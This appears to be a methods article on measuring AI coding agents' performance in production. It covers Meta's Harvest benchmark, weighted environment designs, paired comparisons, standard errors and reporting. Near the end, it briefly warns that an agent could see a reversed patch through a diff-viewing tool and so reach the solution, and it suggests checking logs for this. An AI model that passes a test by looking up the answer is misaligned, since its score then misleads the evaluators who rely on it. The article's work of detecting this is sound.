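Five models attempted each of the 132 tasks three times. Their average solve rates ranged from 42.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?* gives 57.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having only 132 tasks creates a standard error of about 4 points, so the data don't show whether Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is best. Jha and colleagues therefore treat the results as tiers rather than a precise ranking.

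GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by about 7 points on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro but trailed it by 1 point on Harvest. Harvest is too small to prove that the lead disappeared, but its results give Meta no reason to rely on that lead. The two benchmarks contain very different work. Nearly half of Harvest's tasks are in Hack, a language that Meta developed, and refactoring and new features are more common among them than bug fixes.

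A production-derived benchmark can also favour its maker's product. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company's own model scores higher than Opus 4.6 on CursorBench (61.3% to 58.2%) but lower on SWE-bench Multilingual (73.7% to 75.8%). Cursor runs CursorBench tasks exactly as its product would, which makes the test more realistic for its users, but it also chose the tasks and trained the model.

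The top score on Harvest doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 would complete 58.2% of Meta developers' requests, because the filters removed many kinds of request:

- Requests whose result the developer rejected or abandoned. An agent had already contributed to an accepted change in every Harvest task, so the tasks are probably easier than average. They may also suit models similar to the one that did the original work.
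- Work over several messages, such as a long debugging session. In JetBrains' data, about half of sessions had more than one message.
- Requests that tests can't grade, including documentation, explanations and changes to a page's appearance.
- Many deletions of unused code, since deleting code rarely makes a failing test pass.

No model solved more than 58.2% of the tasks, even though an assistant had already helped to complete them. The developer may have written part of the accepted change, and the tests may reject other good solutions. The tasks also lack the developer's unsaved or uncommitted edits, which Jha and colleagues plan to restore from workspace recordings.

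A company that copies this method should count how many requests it excludes for each reason. It could then have developers grade the agents' work on a random sample of, say, 50 excluded requests. That is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to notice if an agent does far worse on them.

### Eight environments on a fixed budget

Harvest's requests come from real use, but its agents all work in Meta's evaluation environment. In the following invented example, a company varies the environment too. It can afford 1,600 runs to compare agents A and B, and it suspects that three features affect the gap between them:

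- The operating system is Linux or Windows.
- Dependencies are prepared (the packages are there and the tests run) or unprepared.
- The workspace is clean or cluttered with leftover files and edits.

These features make eight combinations. With 100 tasks, each of the two agents can attempt every task once in each combination, for 100 × 8 × 2 = 1,600 runs.

| Row | System | Dependencies | Workspace | Share of the company's work | A | B |
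|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux | Prepared | Clean | 15% | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | Linux | Prepared | Cluttered | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | Linux | Unprepared | Clean | 5% | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | Linux | Unprepared | Cluttered | 15% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | Windows | Prepared | Clean | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| 6 | Windows | Prepared | Cluttered | 15% | 45% | 50% |
| 7 | Windows | Unprepared | Clean | 5% | 30% | 45% |
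| 8 | Windows | Unprepared | Cluttered | 10% | 20% | 40% |

A leads by 5 points in row 1, the usual benchmark container. Weighting the rows by their shares gives A 49.75% and B 54.25%, so B leads by 4.5 points overall.

The shares are estimates, so the evaluator should check how much they would have to change to reverse the result. If the other rows kept their relative sizes, row 1 would have to grow from 15% to about 55% of the work before A caught up, so a small error in the count wouldn't reverse the result.

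Before running any agent, the evaluator should apply the known correct change in all eight combinations and drop tasks whose tests fail in any of them. Otherwise a test that is broken on Windows would look like an agent's failure. Bugs that exist only on Windows need a separate set of tasks.

### Why the same tasks should run in every environment

Pairing means running the same task under both conditions and comparing the two results. Suppose that A's results in rows 1 and 5 break down like this:

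| Result for A | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Solved on both systems | 50 |
| Solved only on Linux | 20 |
| Solved only on Windows | 5 |
| Solved on neither | 25 |

Agent A solves 70 of 100 tasks on Linux and 55 of the same 100 on Windows, a difference of 15 points with a standard error of about 4.8 points. The 75 tasks with the same result on both systems don't affect the difference. If the company had used 100 tasks on Linux and 100 different ones on Windows, the standard error would be about 6.8 points, because one set might happen to be harder. It would take about twice as many runs to match the precision of using the same tasks on both systems.

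Jarmak gives the general formula for the average difference over n tasks:

```
variance = (variance of x + variance of y − 2 × covariance of x and y) / n
```

Here x and y are the results under the two conditions. When the same tasks tend to be hard under both, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference shrinks. Pairing reduces the variance of comparisons between agents in the same way, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it generally because it adds statistical power without requiring more runs.

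Pairing works only if everything except the feature under test stays the same. Jarmak found that one of her own designs broke this rule. One condition altered the repository before the agent saw it, so tasks with the same name differed between conditions. In the example, the clutter must not change the correct answer, and time limits and tool permissions must match across conditions.

If the company has thousands of tasks and only needs to measure one agent's overall lead over the other, it would learn more by giving both agents more tasks, each in one or two environments, than by running fewer tasks in all eight. But real tasks are usually scarce; Meta, for example, had only 132.

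### The standard error of the weighted score

The 800 runs of each agent don't count as 800 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 100 tasks. A correct calculation treats the task as the unit:

1. For each task, multiply A's eight results (1 for success, 0 for failure) by the eight shares and add them up. This gives A's score on that task.
2. Do the same for B and subtract A's score from B's.
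3. Calculate the standard deviation of the 100 differences and divide it by √100.

If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 3.0 points, and the 95% interval for B's 4.5-point lead runs from −1.4 to +10.4. B is probably better for this company, but the interval includes zero, so the data don't prove it.

Ignoring the repeated use of tasks would make the results look far more certain than they are. If A's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of its overall score is 4.0 points, but a formula that treats all 800 runs as independent gives 1.9 points.

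If the company could double its budget, it should usually add tasks rather than repeat runs. Doubling the tasks would lower the standard error of B's lead from 3.0 to 2.1 points. If half of the variance in the differences comes from random variation between runs of the same task, running the same 100 tasks twice would cost as much but lower the standard error only to 2.6 points.

Tasks from the same repository also tend to succeed or fail together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with public results from 129 entries on SWE-bench Verified. When 40 tasks came from two repositories, the scores varied about 1.25 times as much as with 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The 40 tasks were therefore worth only about 26 random ones. As a rough guide, the standard error grows by this factor:

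```
√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

Here m is the number of tasks per repository, and ρ measures how similar results are within a repository. Qiu's typical value for ρ is 0.037. At that value, an agent's standard error grows by 7% with five tasks from each of 20 repositories, and by 68% with 50 tasks from each of two.

Statistical corrections can't make up for having very few repositories. One common method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole repositories from the evaluation. When Qiu applied it to 40 tasks from two repositories, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did.

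If all Windows runs use one image, the company likewise learns only about that image, not how much its Windows laptops differ. For each row, it should build several images from real developers' machines and assign them to tasks at random. Both agents should use the same image on each task.

A report also needs to say which score its margin of error applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and shows that some pairs of models differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The company in the example needs accuracy on the wider set, because its developers won't send the same 100 tasks again. The company's interval is also only approximate, because it relies on a normal approximation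 that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against for fewer than a few hundred tasks.

### When half the combinations are enough

Some researchers already test every combination of features. *EO-Agents* (2026) assigns two models to three roles in all eight possible ways to separate each role's effect from the others'. But each added two-valued feature doubles the number of combinations, so six would need 64.

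A fractional design tests only some of them. In the example, the company could use rows 1, 4, 6 and 7. Each value of each feature appears in two of these rows, and each pair of values from different features appears once. The evaluator then chooses weights that match the company's overall shares of Windows (40%), unprepared dependencies (35%) and cluttered workspaces (65%):

| Row | Weight | A | B |
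|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 6 | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| 7 | 5% | 30% | 45% |

The estimates are 50.25% for A and 54.25% for B, so B leads by 4.0 points, close to the 4.5 from the full design. The same 1,600 runs now cover 200 tasks instead of 100. Even if the standard deviation of the differences rises to 34 points because each task has fewer runs, the standard error falls from 3.0 to 2.4 points.

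The half design works if each feature changes an agent's success rate by about the same number of points regardless of the other features. It fails when features interact. If A's success rate in row 8 were 0% instead of 20%, its true score would be 47.75%, but the half design would still give 50.25% because it leaves out that row.

Meta found an interaction of this kind on Harvest. Files describing the codebase raised the solve rate by 6.4 points in a basic harness, but gave no benefit in one with about three times as many tools. Jha and colleagues suggest that the better tools already supplied the information in the files. An evaluator who tested the files in only one harness would have given wrong advice to users of the other.

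A half design is therefore suitable when the company wants to find out which of many features matter, or when earlier runs show little interaction between features. The company could also run about 20 tasks on each combination the design leaves out, to check for a large drop in performance. It shouldn't skip a combination that is both common and likely to cause trouble.

### Checking the prediction against use

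Even a carefully weighted score is a prediction, and the best way to check it is a randomised experiment on live users. Such experiments are slow, and the company in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a study of a conversational assistant, can run only a few. The paper argues that an offline score can help the company decide which changes to test live, but only after someone has measured how well the score predicts the results of live experiments. The researchers finalise their predictions before the users concerned see the new version, so they can't adjust the scoring afterwards.

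The company could do the same by recording the predicted and observed difference each time it changes its agent. Predicting the right direction for eight of ten changes would be encouraging, because guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. The company would need to check separately whether the evaluation predicts the sizes of the differences.

Some effects won't appear in an offline score. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) concerns short suggestions in a code editor, not agents. With the model unchanged, developers dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing ones they had already ignored. A benchmark that scored only the model's suggestions would have shown no improvement.

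Data from ordinary use can't replace the offline evaluation either. Each repository in Zhang and colleagues' online data uses only one code review tool, so nobody can compare two tools on the same change.

### Cost, privacy and reproducibility

A representative evaluation can be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference, the company in the example would need about 280 tasks, or roughly 4,500 runs in the full design. At $2 per run, the cost limit in some SWE-Bench Pro tests, the runs would cost about $9,000, not counting staff time. That may be worthwhile for a company with 300 developers, but it is hard to justify for one with five.

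Research-Driven Engineering Leadership suggests that a company can learn more from a few dozen tasks taken from its own sessions than from a public leaderboard. Those tasks are more relevant, but so few can reveal only large differences between agents. If two agents get different results on a quarter of tasks, running each agent once on 36 tasks would reliably detect only gaps of about 23 percentage points or more. A small team could use its own tasks to rule out an agent that fails badly, then choose among the rest by price.

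Companies that frequently repeat an evaluation can save money by running only part of it. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 runs of a benchmark for a data-analysis agent at Meta. Running all 519 questions takes about three hours. A fixed set of 200 questions, chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty, gave an estimated score that was off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. Choosing each question based on earlier answers reduced the error to 1.0 points, but Meta used the fixed set because it was simpler to run.

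These errors are measured against the full benchmark, so a subset of an unrepresentative benchmark is still unrepresentative. She and Lin recommend choosing the subset again after major changes to the agent and occasionally running the full benchmark.

Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing results than to running the evaluation. A company can test agents on its own code without publishing it. It can also count environments (step 3) without reading anyone's conversations, because it needs only facts such as the operating system and whether the tests ran. Harvest contains proprietary code, so Meta didn't release it, but Meta did share the method and its classifier prompts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Outsiders still have to trust the company about tasks they can't see.

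Rolling benchmarks are also harder to reproduce because their tasks change between versions. Two agents tested on the same version can still be compared. To compare agents over time, Jha and colleagues suggest using the tasks that stay in the benchmark from one version to the next. A company could also rerun an old agent on the new tasks if its model is still available.

Evaluators can make an evaluation with varied environments repeatable by saving each image and recording which task used it. With a single fixed environment, the result may depend on something incidental, such as a folder name. Jarmak cites machine-learning experiments in which randomly varying many incidental conditions and averaging the results came close to controlling each one separately, with about 51 times less computing. A company could vary minor features this way and keep the full design for the few it thinks might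 change the gap.

### When one standard container is better

In the example, the company could instead use all 1,600 runs on row 1, the standard container, with both agents attempting the same 800 tasks once each. If the agents get different results on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error of A's 5-point lead would be about 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 for the weighted score. The result would be more precise, but it would cover only 15% of the company's work and favour the wrong agent.

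That precision is valuable when the question really is about the container. It is the right choice in several cases:

- A developer of models wants to know whether a new version is better than the last. Differences between laptops would only add noise.
- Many outside teams submit results to a public leaderboard. They need the same tasks, limits and software, and nobody can specify one target that suits every reader.
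- The agent will itself run in a container, as GitHub's cloud agent does. The container should then match that service.
- Earlier tests show that the environment lowers all the agents' scores about equally, so their differences carry over.
- One agent leads by far more than any plausible effect of the environment.

Companies can use a standard container to eliminate weak agents, then test the best two or three in varied environments. They should keep any agent that scores within several points of the leader in the container, because B trails there in this example but leads overall.

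### What to report

Shared standards for reporting are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft covering language models and agents until 31 March 2026. For a reader to judge whether a coding result applies to a particular team, the report should include:

- The intended target: which developers, tasks and decision the result is for, and how the evaluator measured the shares.
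- The images: operating system, installed tools, the state of the repository and any files added as clutter, with an identifier for each image.
- Resources: processors, guaranteed memory, the hard memory limit, and limits on time, tokens and money.
- Network access, including blocked sites, package servers, credentials and any simulated faults.
- The exact model and harness versions, the reasoning setting, the tools, the instruction files and the dates of the runs.
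- Exclusions: how many candidate tasks each filter removed, and how many runs the evaluator discarded or repeated.
- Results for each stratum, with its weight, the number of tasks, repositories and images, and the standard error.
- Results for each task, so that others can compare agents in pairs or apply their own weights.
- Cost and number of steps. The public CursorBench leaderboard gives both for each model and reasoning level, as Epoch AI notes.

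The evaluator should also log everything the agent received, did and submitted, and how the grader reached its decision. These logs can help reveal faulty tasks. In τ-bench, the simulated airline service, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. When they removed those 25, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

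Evaluators can also use logs to find successes that shouldn't count. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool for viewing local changes could show the agent the reversed patch, and therefore the solution. Evaluators can search the logs for uses of that tool, have people check a sample of the results, and compare how often the agent used it in successful and failed runs.

The company in the example could report its result like this: "On our payments team's single-message requests that tests can grade, B leads A by 4.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +10.4). We weighted the results to match the team's work, which is 60% on Linux and 40% on Windows. We did not test macOS, tasks that take several messages, or edits by colleagues during a run."
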